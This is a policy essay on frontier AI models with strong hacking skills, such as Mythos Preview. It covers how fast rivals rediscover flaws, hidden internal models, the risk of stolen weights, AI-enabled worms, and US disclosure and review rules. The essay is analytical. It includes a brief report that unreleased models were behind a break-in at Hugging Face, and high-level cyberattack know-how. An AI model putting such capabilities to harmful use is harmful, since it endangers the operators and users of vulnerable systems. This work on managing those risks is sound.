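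It is less clear how much the flaws found by different models overlap. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier allowed that models from a month or a year earlier might have found what Mythos found, but thought that models from five years earlier could not have. Chauvin thinks Mythos found thousands of flaws mostly because nobody had pointed an earlier model at the code. In his view, serious flaws are often easy to spot when someone reads the right lines and looks for trouble. If so, a rival could rebuild much of Anthropic's list with a fairly good model that is weaker than Mythos and enough money to run it over all the code.

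Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier tools together found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it searched, and that no later model will find as many old flaws there. Some commentators instead took the thousands of findings as a sign that the supply of flaws is endless. If Chauvin is right, the next stronger model should find far fewer flaws in the same code. Chauvin was least sure about weaknesses in cryptography, and the encryption discoveries made public in December 2026 suggest that this caution was sensible.

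Google reported in May 2026 that attackers, too, had used AI to find a zero-day. One case isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but it shows that defenders and governments aren't the only ones using AI this way.

A second finder may also be more likely than before to exploit a flaw. According to Chauvin, CISA added about 240 entries in 2025 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, while about 4,000 flaws received the highest severity rating. Chauvin attributes most of this gap to attackers' lack of time. A criminal group that found a flaw in an obscure hospital system might once have ignored it, because writing the exploit and breaking in by hand would have cost more than the group could earn from the attack. If a model does that work cheaply, the same discovery leads to an attack.

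The yearly rate is therefore a poor guide to how soon others will find the flaws that a model has found. Suppose a developer holds 1,000 such flaws. At 12.7 percent a year, others will have found 127 by the end of the first year. Now suppose a rival gets an equally good model after eight months, runs it over the same code and finds 750 of the same flaws within weeks. The developer may not notice. An agency that reviews its secrets once a year, as the American charter requires, could miss the change for most of a year. It would do better to review them again whenever a much stronger model comes out.

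### How soon other developers catch up

Two researchers can find the same software flaw by luck, on any day. Catching up on an AI capability is much less random, because rivals train models on purpose, with similar chips and partly similar methods. Almost none of them will have the capability in the first month, and almost all the serious ones probably will after several years. A developer hiding a capability therefore faces something closer to a deadline, which it can only guess, than a constant yearly risk of being matched.

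Independent tests give some idea of how far ahead Mythos Preview was. At the UK AI Security Institute, it solved 73 percent of the expert-level hacking exercises. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them. In the institute's 32-step simulated attack, it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. On ExploitBench, one of the tests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about 70 percent of Mythos Preview's score, based on results that Mosk reports. The difference in scores doesn't show how many months of work it would take to close the gap.

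More than 100 security experts disagreed, calling Mythos "not uniquely good" in a letter opposing a government directive. Their claim is much easier to defend for finding flaws than for writing exploits, where it is hard to reconcile with the ExploitBench scores. Chauvin makes a similar distinction. Earlier models could find plenty of flaws when asked, but mostly failed to write exploits for real targets, and Mythos Preview was much better at this. So a rival might already be able to find many of the flaws on Anthropic's list but still be months behind in exploiting them.

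Chinese developers were further behind. In tests that Mosk cites, the Chinese models of the time were worse than Mythos Preview at both finding and exploiting flaws. Public disclosures are consistent with this. By June 2026 the Glasswing firms were disclosing more than four times as many flaws a month as in 2025, while Chinese firms showed no comparable increase, although they could use models from DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese developers. The disclosures are weaker evidence than the tests, because a firm with a good model may not use it to search its own products, or may not publish the flaws it finds.

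In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Open-weight models matter more for misuse, since anyone can run them without a developer watching. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models lag about eight months behind the best models. If that holds for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open-weight model of similar ability should arrive around December 2026.

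That date could easily be wrong by several months. The eight-month figure is for general progress, and open-weight developers may be further behind in hacking, or less far behind. The eight months should also be counted from before the announcement, since Glasswing's launch partners were already using the model in March and Anthropic had it earlier. Eight months is not long for the open-source maintainers doing the repairs, who after more than five months had still not patched most of the flaws in Anthropic's early reports.

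A short lag weakens the case for keeping a capability secret, much as frequent rediscovery weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret. If others will have the capability within a year anyway, the developer is mainly choosing whether the public hears about it before or after that happens. This doesn't mean the developer should release the model, because hospitals could use even an eight-month lag to install patches, and publishing the weights on the first day would give up that time.

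### Whether an announcement speeds rivals up

News that a software flaw exists can be enough to lead others to it. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that an experienced colleague who hears only that a particular library contains a flaw will go and find it, so many of them avoid talking about their work even hypothetically. Published flaws have a similar effect, because many researchers then search the same part of the program. Herr and colleagues mention Microsoft's malware scanner, in which Silvanovich and another researcher, Tavis Ormandy, had found several flaws by 2017. Anyone who followed their work would have guessed that the scanner contained more.

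A hint like that works because it narrows the search from millions of lines of code to a few thousand. The news that an AI model has become good at hacking narrows the search much less. Mythos Preview's skill was a by-product of general improvements that Anthropic's rivals were already pursuing because customers pay for them. The rivals would probably have developed the same ability even if Anthropic had said nothing.

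The answer would be different for a capability that depends on an unexpected method. If a company announced that it had trained a leading model at a tenth of the usual cost, rivals would learn that such a method exists and might assign their best researchers to look for it. Such an announcement would be much closer to naming the software library that contains a vulnerability.

An announcement can also make rivals try harder, as Charnock and colleagues fear, even if they learn nothing technical from it. Kokotajlo thinks this effect is small because the leading companies are already racing about as hard as they can. The events of 2026 don't show whether he is right. A large model takes months to train and test, so any rival model released in the weeks after Anthropic's announcement was already well under way. The announcement may have sped up later models, but nobody knows when they would have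 come out without it.

Mosk found that researchers who had searched for flaws only in the Glasswing firms' products shifted towards other firms' code after the launch. They may have moved because the publicity led them to expect Mythos to find flaws in those products first, or because they found fewer flaws left to report. Attackers could have made the same move, but nobody can see which code they search.

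A developer can judge better than anyone else what an announcement would give away, because it knows where the capability came from. If the capability was a side effect of general progress, rivals are probably already approaching it, and staying silent mostly keeps defenders from learning about it. If it came from one clever idea that can be explained in a few sentences, the developer has more reason to be vague about what it has achieved. But it also has less reason to assume that others will take long to find the idea once they start looking.

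## How a hidden lead turns into sudden harm

A secret stock of flaws or capabilities can cause sudden harm after growing for months or years without outsiders noticing. During that time, the people it threatens don't strengthen their defences because they don't know what to defend against. Then a leak, theft or release gives others access to the stock. The damage then depends on how fast the new holders can use it and how fast everyone else can respond.

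With EternalBlue, the first two steps took more than five years and the last two took a few months. There was no known mass outbreak while the Shadow Brokers kept the stolen tool to themselves, but WannaCry struck within a month after they published it. Publishing the tool did more harm than stealing it, because a theft adds only one holder if the thief keeps the secret, while publication can add thousands.

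An exploit does nothing until somebody runs it, but an AI model can cause harm while its developer is still keeping it secret. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) attributes the break-in at Hugging Face to unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### When to use a secret tool

A government with a secret exploit has to choose between using it now and saving it for a more important occasion. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives a simple mathematical model of this choice.

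The stakes are what the holder would gain by using the tool now. The holder knows today's stakes and how often high stakes occur, but not when they will next occur. Stealth is the probability that a tool used now will still work next year, and persistence is the probability that a tool left unused now will still work next year. An exploit has low stealth if victims are likely to notice the attack, and low persistence if somebody is likely to find and patch the flaw anyway.

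The best policy is to set a threshold and use the tool whenever the stakes reach it. Suppose the stakes reach the threshold with probability *p* in any year, and the average gain is then *G*. The tool's total value to its holder is

*V* = *pG* / [1 − *wP* + *pw*(*P* − *S*)]

where *P* is persistence, *S* is stealth, and *w* is a discount for having to wait, which Axelrod and Iliev set at 0.9. A lower threshold means more frequent use, but the average gain is smaller and the tool wears out sooner.

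In their example, each year's stakes are a die roll from 1 to 6, and using the tool halves its chance of lasting another year. If an unused tool has only a 10 percent chance of lasting another year, the holder should use it whatever the die shows. At 90 percent, the holder should wait for a 3 or higher, and at 100 percent, for a 4 or higher. High stealth favours using the tool sooner, since there is little point in saving a tool that will still work after use. Rare but enormous stakes favour waiting. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and an unused tool is certain to last, the holder should wait for 16 or 32.

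A stock of exploits can go unused for years and still be dangerous. Axelrod and Iliev warn countries not to judge their own vulnerability by the attacks they see when little is at stake, because an attacker may be saving its exploits for when the stakes are higher.

The model predates WannaCry, but it also helps explain the rush to use an exploit after a leak. While the NSA alone had EternalBlue, the exploit's persistence was high. By the time the Shadow Brokers published it, Microsoft had released a patch and owners were installing it, so anyone who downloaded the exploit had good reason to use it quickly. Criminals have little reason to wait anyway, because a stolen credit card number is worth about the same from one year to the next. When stakes are constant, the best policy is to use a tool as soon as possible and for as long as possible.

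Faster discovery of flaws has a similar effect on tools that haven't leaked. Axelrod and Iliev made this argument about the growing market for exploits, but it applies just as well to AI that searches for flaws. In the die example, if persistence falls from 90 to 50 percent, the best threshold drops from 3 to 2 and the tool loses about 30 percent of its value. As defenders search more code with models like Mythos, some governments may use their saved exploits before the flaws are patched.

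The model treats a lost tool as worth nothing to its former holder, so it leaves out the harm that critics of stockpiling care about most, which is attackers turning the tool on the holder's allies. Suppose a holder has a 5 percent chance each year of losing a tool to someone who will publish it, and the damage would be 100 on the scale of the die. Keeping the tool then causes an average of 5 in damage each year, more than the average roll of 3.5. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge a related problem with Stuxnet, the worm that disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Its code escaped unexpectedly, and they suspect that its makers gave too little weight to the consequences.

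People sometimes fail to prepare even when a danger isn't secret. In 2010 China controlled 97 percent of the world's exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need, and other countries had stopped their own production because Chinese supplies were cheaper. They invested in alternatives only after China halted exports during a dispute with Japan. Disclosing a danger gives people time to prepare, but some will wait until it has hurt someone.

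### The size of the hidden lead

Unlike a software exploit, an AI model doesn't become less useful when its developer uses it internally. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, its stealth (the chance it stays usable after being used) is about as high as its persistence (the chance it stays usable if held back), so the developer has no reason to save it for later.

Internal use can then enlarge the lead. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex. He called the model Astra probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release, and said it had raised productivity so much that his team moved some plans forward by six months. He had a product to promote, so the six-month figure may be exaggerated.

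Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya described this hidden frontier in their August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers. They pointed out that a country wanting to match the leaders would have to steal internal models, since public models are already months old when they are released. At the time, the length of software task that the best models could complete was doubling about every seven months, so an internal model six months ahead of the public one could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. By late 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, and a six-month lead meant tasks about 3.2 times as long.

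The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the delay itself to grow as well. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) lists the work that a public release requires, such as building safeguards, arranging secure access through cloud companies and training the model to make slides and videos. None of this work speeds up the developer's own research, so a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first has less and less reason to do it.

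The clearest public evidence of the lead comes from mathematics, where outsiders can check a result without using the model that produced it. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to settle for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. Then, in six papers dated 4 December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the disproof needed a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. The proof-checking program Lean accepted the central theorem.

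These results establish a large lead in mathematics, but they reveal little about hacking or biology. They are also a poor guide to how many months ahead the hidden models are, because outsiders don't know when the models first became able to do such work. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had also advanced rapidly in cybersecurity and AI research. The sources are anonymous, but the proofs make their account easier to believe.

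### One jump or four steps

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the number of hours the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

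Suppose one developer releases its best model every three months while another keeps everything internal for a year. Both start at a task length of 27 hours and improve at METR's rate. A year contains 3.33 doublings, so task length grows about tenfold for both, to roughly 272 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. In three months, it grows about 1.8 times.

| Month | Best public model, with quarterly releases | Best public model, after a year's secrecy |
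|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 3 | 48 hours | 27 hours |
| 6 | 86 hours | 27 hours |
| 9 | 153 hours | 27 hours |
| 12 | 272 hours | 272 hours |

The public has access to the same capabilities by the end of the year under either release schedule. With quarterly releases, defenders can study a 48-hour model nine months before they have to deal with a 272-hour one, whereas after a year of secrecy they face the whole increase in a day. If someone steals the hidden model in the eleventh month, attackers may be using it before most defenders know it exists.

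The growth rate in this example is more reliable than the hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, which would put the year's jump between about 8 and 13 times. The hours could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true doubling time could still be different if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

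Outsiders can also extend METR's public trend during the year to guess roughly how capable the hidden models have become. A government might spend more on security because of that guess, but a hospital can't use it to decide which of its machines to fix first.

Smaller steps help only if defenders can keep up with them. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, puts the average time organisations take to patch a flaw at 243 days. If new models came out every quarter, many organisations would still be patching flaws found by one model when the next two were released. Attackers need about three hours to start using a flaw after its disclosure, down from ten months five years ago.

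Patel wants a law to limit the jump. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a new model to help build a stronger one. Patel would require the developer to add safeguards against misuse and then keep the model on public release for at least 90 days during this period. He argues that if a company can't trust its monitoring enough to let customers use a model, it can't trust the model to build its successor. His rule would keep the public closer to the frontier, but attackers would also get each new model sooner and could look for ways around its safeguards.

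### Task length is not harm

A model that can complete tasks ten times as long won't necessarily do ten times as much damage. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and models do best when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on such open-ended work. An attack involves both kinds of task. A program can check whether an exploit works, but choosing what to steal from a company and avoiding notice for months take judgment.

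Harm can also depend on a single difficult step. Suppose an attack needs an exploit that would take an expert 100 hours to write. In the example above, the rise from 27 to 86 hours might change little, but the next release, at 153 hours, could put the attack within reach of many people at once. Harm could therefore arrive suddenly even with quarterly releases, although defenders would have seen the earlier models and could prepare for the next one.

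Anyone who steals a model also has to run it. A criminal gang with a few rented servers could run far fewer copies than a developer with its own data centres, so it would search less code and attack fewer targets at a time. The gang would still need people who could turn network access into money. Healey expects even attackers with AI to struggle with long operations to steal precise information from determined defenders.

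### A stolen method and computers already in place

A stolen training method takes longer to use than a stolen model, but it can produce a larger jump in capability if the thief already has the computers. If the method cuts the computing a model needs to a quarter, the thief's next training run can produce a model that would previously have needed four times as many chips. Buying the extra chips and building a data center for them would probably take years and be hard to hide. A training run takes months, and outsiders may notice nothing until the new model appears.

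How much a thief gains from a stolen method depends on how well the method works with the thief's computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much progress comes from methods that help only with very large amounts of computing power. A small company would gain little by stealing one of these. The most dangerous thief would be a government or large firm that had plenty of chips and was behind mainly in how it used them.

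Anthropic evidently thinks its methods would help rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's finding that AI capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. If so, a thief who took the methods but had no comparable model to do the research would catch up for a while and then start to fall behind again.

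### What the maker of a worm needs

The most detailed account of how an AI capability might lead to sudden damage is about computer worms. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimate how many people could release a worm like WannaCry or NotPetya, how many would want to, and how much damage it would do.

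The ability to launch a large-scale cyberattack depends mainly on getting an "elite exploit". Such an exploit runs the attacker's code on a remote machine with at least administrator privileges, requires no click from the victim, and works on more than 10 million systems. Developing one is much harder than preparing the rest of the attack, by a factor of ten or more in many estimates. The makers of WannaCry and NotPetya avoided that work by using exploits stolen from the NSA.

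Many people might be willing to cause this kind of harm. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines, and Halstead and Righetti think better security stopped them. But hackers' motives have also changed. Healey recalls that early attackers often wanted amusement or bragging rights, partly because they had no easy way to make money from a break-in. Criminals now have better ways to make money than releasing a worm, and WannaCry earned its makers little.

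The damage could be much greater than in 2017. Halstead and Righetti put WannaCry's cost at about $1 billion and NotPetya's at about $10 billion. They think worst-case versions, with modest changes to the code, could plausibly have caused around $100 billion in damage. One such change would have been leaving out the feature that accidentally stopped WannaCry after seven hours.

Halstead and Righetti then surveyed security experts and successful forecasters, 17 to 21 people per round. They asked them to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, and that anyone could download the model without safeguards. The median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled. In their risk model, expected damage from the first major worm rose by $1 billion to $10 billion a year. With so few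 respondents, these figures are only rough orders of magnitude.

The report's figures for how many attackers exist show why the change could be abrupt. It estimates that there are about 5 states in the top class, 10 to 50 in the next, and 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers. If a quarter of those hackers could suddenly build elite exploits, 2,500 to 25,000 more people would have that ability. Even if only one in a thousand used it in a given year, there would be roughly 3 to 25 new attackers. The respondents expected risk to rise much less than the number of capable people, so they presumably thought that fear of arrest, lack of motive or better defences would stop nearly all of these people.

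If a leading spy agency stole a model's weights, that would add little to the risk of worms, because such agencies can probably build elite exploits already. The risk would rise sharply if the agency published the weights, or if an open-weight developer caught up.

The attack could still fail in many ways. For example, defenders with the same model might find and patch the flaw during the three months of work. But once the worm is released, it is too late to start looking. SQL Slammer, a worm released in January 2003, scanned more than 90 percent of the internet in under ten minutes, and the bank where Healey worked cut itself off from the internet for a week while it patched the flaw.

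Halstead and Righetti also asked about giving defenders the model four months before its public release. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months was enough, and some thought the later release would undo much of the benefit. Respondents completed the survey before Mythos existed. The median expert expected AI to reach the described level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative and can't rule out that an unrestricted model as good as Mythos would already reach that level.

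### The test on classified systems

One report suggests that even the best-guarded networks contain flaws that such a model can find quickly. In June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Senator Mark Warner had said at a hearing on 11 June that the tool had broken into almost all of the classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours". He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and Cyber Command.

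Warner's statement is second-hand, and the NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. Within two weeks of the hearing, the summary above The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) attributed the words to the NSA chief himself. The official's claim is also weaker than Warner's, because finding a flaw in a system is easier than breaking into it.

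The conditions of the test matter as much as the result. Governments normally keep classified networks separate from the internet. If the testers started inside those networks, the test didn't show that the model could break in, and a foreign agency would still need another way in, such as bribing an employee. The public also doesn't know whether anyone was defending the systems at the time.

The claim that the model found serious flaws within hours is quite believable, given the British tests and what it found in other software. The claim of "almost all" is more doubtful. If even the weaker claim is true, those systems had been vulnerable for some time without their owners knowing. The owners learned of the flaws through an authorised test, so they had a chance to repair them before an enemy with a similar model tried the same thing. Defenders lose that chance when a developer keeps a capability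 entirely to itself.

### Whether harm comes suddenly or gradually

Some evidence points to a slower process, in which attackers take time to learn what a new model is good for and defenders improve alongside them. According to figures Healey cites, several measures of cybercrime have roughly doubled since 2025, which is a serious increase but took more than a year. Mosk found no rise in the number of exploited flaws in the six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Patel notes a similar delay in the economy, where the data don't yet show AI automating any white-collar job from end to end.

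This evidence does not rule out a sudden jump in harm. Mythos stayed mostly with selected defenders, and the capability has not yet spread widely. The evidence so far covers only the period when a holder still controls the secret, and that period was also quiet for EternalBlue.

Healey combines the two views in his own forecast. He expects a period like the years around 2000, when a new worm disrupted large parts of the internet every few months. Each outbreak was sudden, but the damage accumulated over years, and companies eventually forced Microsoft to write safer software. He cites an estimate of more than $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, although Halstead and Righetti found many estimates of damage from past worms unreliable.

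The release of an open-weight model that could write exploits as well as Mythos Preview would be a much better test. If harm comes suddenly, attacks should rise sharply within a few months of the release, and some should come from people who could not have written such exploits themselves. If harm comes gradually, attacks should keep rising at about the rate they have since 2025, mostly from groups that were already active. If researchers also knew when each developer first had a capability internally, they could check whether attacks rise more after a long period of secrecy than after a short one.

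Criminals would provide the earliest evidence, since they have little reason to save a working tool. If they had such a model for six months and no major worm appeared, the case for expecting sudden harm would be considerably weaker. Six months without an attack by governments would be much weaker evidence, because outsiders can't tell a government that is saving its exploits for a war from one that has none.

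## Who decides what stays hidden, and who checks

When an AI developer discovers that an unreleased model can do something dangerous, it normally decides alone whom to tell and who may use the model. It can profit from secrecy, which lets it use the model for its own research without helping rivals, or from an announcement, which advertises a product that few people can yet test. A government that made the decision instead would also have a conflict of interest, because its intelligence agencies and military want some of the same capabilities. Everyone else has to judge the decision without seeing the model.

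The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) settles arguments between agencies about flaws the government already holds. A dangerous AI capability usually belongs to a company, so officials may not know there is anything to decide.

### The case for public rules

Aspen Digital's paper, by Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at the cable company Comcast, argues that no developer, however good its intentions, should decide alone who gets early access to a model with strong hacking skills. One reason is that phone networks, power grids, factories and banks run different software, and an AI developer can't tell which of them most needs help. If it overlooks an industry, flaws in that industry's software may stay unfixed until similar models are widely available.

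Garg and his colleagues also worry about competition. JPMorganChase, for example, was a launch partner in Project Glasswing. A bank outside the programme could only guess whether Anthropic considered it risky, considered it unimportant, or had no contacts there, and customers might prefer JPMorganChase for its better tools. Comcast was not a launch partner either, so it has an interest in wider access, but that does not weaken the argument.

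One proposal is for AI developers to follow the example of software flaw reporting. In the early years, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately, and companies sometimes denied the flaws and often treated the researchers as attackers. Carnegie Mellon University set up a coordination centre in the late 1980s, other organisations copied it, and together they turned their practices into international standards. Flaws stayed private until companies had patches, but everyone could read the rules. This is a good model for access to AI, but it took decades to develop, and an AI developer's lead over its rivals may last less than a year.

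### A government that could hold models back

Dean Ball accepts that models like Mythos shouldn't go straight to the public, but he doesn't want the government to have sole control over their release. He argues that a regulator that could block releases on its own would have a "massive incentive" to hoard models, since governments gain from hacking in a way that software companies do not. Hoarding would deprive the economy of the models, and the world's software would become safer only unevenly. He also asks readers of each party to imagine the other party's leaders with that power.

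Ball's other objection is practical. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing AI models, had a budget of less than $10 million, and the White House had just fired CAISI's new director for having come from Anthropic. Ball also understood that Anthropic had asked the White House for permission to give Mythos to more infrastructure companies, and that the White House had refused without a formal process or any particular legal authority. He called this a licensing regime with no basis in law.

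In its place, he proposes that CAISI, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies set a threshold for how well a model can find software flaws. Developers would have to stagger the release of any model above it. The threshold could never be lower than the score of the best open-weight model, because holding back a model no better than one anyone can download protects nobody. Testers would score each model with no safeguards, with the safeguards trained into it, and with the developer's external filters added, then average the results.

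The average could hide a serious danger. Suppose a model scores 90 without safeguards, 40 with trained safeguards and 10 once filters are added, while the best open-weight model scores 50. The average is about 47, so the developer could release the model to everyone. But a thief who copied the weights would not get the filters and could probably remove the trained safeguards, leaving a model that scores 90.

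In the longer run, Ball wants private, nonpartisan organisations to verify developers' safety claims, with the government licensing and overseeing them. He expects philanthropists without a conflict of interest to pay for this work. He discloses that he is affiliated with Fathom, a nonprofit that has worked on state bills to authorise such bodies. These organisations could make it harder for a president to punish a company he dislikes. They would not settle whether an intelligence agency may use a model that the public can't, where, by Ball's own argument, the temptation is strongest.

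His warning about hoarding applies mainly to the power to block releases indefinitely. A regulator that could only delay a model for a fixed period, and had to publish its reasons afterwards, would have little chance to hoard anything.

### Three proposals for an AI process

In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues designed the most complete system, in which a government coordinator passes reports of dangerous capabilities to those who can respond. Developers of the most advanced models would have to report, and anyone else could do so voluntarily. No existing agency is responsible for some capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers, so the coordinator would track those itself. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that 15 people with about $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports.

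People have several reasons to keep quiet about hidden AI capabilities. Companies fear that officials will leak their trade secrets. Employees and testers have often signed confidentiality agreements. A researcher who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets, to prove that it can, might even be committing a crime. A disclosure coordinator would therefore need to offer legal protections before it could expect many voluntary reports.

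In one of their invented cases, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, and agencies then work with the developer to use the model to find and repair flaws. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model but achieves almost nothing with it, an outcome that depends on somebody having installed the patches. The first half of the case is fairly close to what happened with Mythos Preview, although Anthropic chose most of the defenders.

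The Aspen Digital proposal, called Responsible Advanced Access, covers only who may use a model early. Garg and his colleagues list five things that public rules must specify: who is eligible, what participants must do in return, who gets access first, who coordinates, and who writes and enforces the rules. They give only partial answers, for example that eligibility should depend on how much harm an organisation's failure would cause, and that participants should share what they learn. They don't want a licensing system, and they suggest that governments may have to help pay, as governments sometimes have for software repairs.

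The third proposal is Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy written while the White House was still considering its response to Mythos. They want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to combine secret intelligence about AI threats with what CAISI learns from companies, and to pass warnings to CISA and other defenders. They point out that CAISI's testing agreements seem to cover only models that a company intends to release, so the government may never test the most powerful ones. They also want CAISI to negotiate access to internal models, and Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

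| Question | US VEP | O'Brien and colleagues | Aspen Digital | Rosen and Covino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must someone report? | New flaws that agencies find, with exceptions | Dangerous capabilities | Lessons from early access | Nothing, but CAISI seeks agreements to test internal models |
| To whom? | A secretariat at the NSA | One government coordinator | Other participants, through existing groups | CAISI and ODNI |
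| Who decides? | A board of agencies | The coordinator decides whom to tell, and they decide how to respond | Left open, but no developer alone | The developer decides on testing, and each agency on its own response |
| By when? | Within days at most stages | Deadlines wanted but not set | In phases, without dates | No dates |
| Who reviews? | The same board, every year | Government testers could audit companies' tests | Left open | Accredited outside auditors |

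Under the VEP, officials must decide whether to disclose a flaw, by a vote if necessary, and the charter favours disclosure. An official who wants to keep a flaw secret must normally ask for permission.

None of the three AI proposals includes a vote or a default in favour of disclosure. O'Brien and colleagues' proposal comes closest to the VEP because it would require reports and have agencies share them. It improves on the VEP by letting people outside government submit reports, but none of its seven recommendations requires anyone to decide when to tell the public about a capability. Aspen Digital's proposal has published criteria, as the VEP does, and would include the private companies that the VEP's board leaves out. However, a developer could comply fully while hiding a model that nobody outside had asked to use. Rosen and Covino would add the outside auditors that the VEP badly needs,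 but they rely on developers to agree to tests.

Rosen and Covino's choice of ODNI is also questionable. ODNI oversees the agencies that would most like to use a hidden capability, and its public record on software flaws is one page covering one year. An agency with no part in spying would be easier to trust, though it would see less of the secret intelligence that Rosen and Covino want defenders to have.

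Reporting deadlines are harder to set for capabilities than for attacks. O'Brien and colleagues point to American rules that give infrastructure companies 72 hours to report a cyberattack and federal agencies one hour. A company usually knows when it discovered a break-in, but a model may get slightly better at hacking every week of its training, so two engineers could disagree in good faith about when the reporting period should have begun. A fixed test, run at set points during training, would reduce such disagreement. Reviews would also have to be more frequent than the VEP's yearly ones, because models improve quickly.

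### The June order

The US government set up a voluntary version of such a process on 2 June 2026. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking skills. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models".

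A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The review therefore comes before even a restricted release like Project Glasswing. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

An earlier draft proposed 90 days. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry, including the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The law firm Ropes & Gray's briefing *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the signed order as voluntary in form but backed by substantial institutions. A later president or Congress could make the review compulsory without having to create many new institutions.

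The NSA has a stronger position here than in the VEP, where other agencies can outvote it. Under the order, other officials can only advise its director. The agency reportedly uses Mythos for offensive operations, so it would be judging models it may also want to use in those operations. Developers can set conditions on how the government uses a model during the review, but the order doesn't specify whether these conditions should rule out hacking.

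Three days later, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, quotes the memorandum's policy to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications". This supports Ball's point that the reviewer is also a customer, though it doesn't prove that anyone intends to hoard models. Forrest adds that the government may never publish its tests, because they are classified. If so, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the NSA has treated two companies alike.

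The order also does little about models that a company never plans to release. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, but the 30 days of access count back from a planned release, so a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers may never reach the access period.

### The directive that shut down Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed licensing, the company received a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using either model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official as confirming that the Commerce Department sent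 the letter. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

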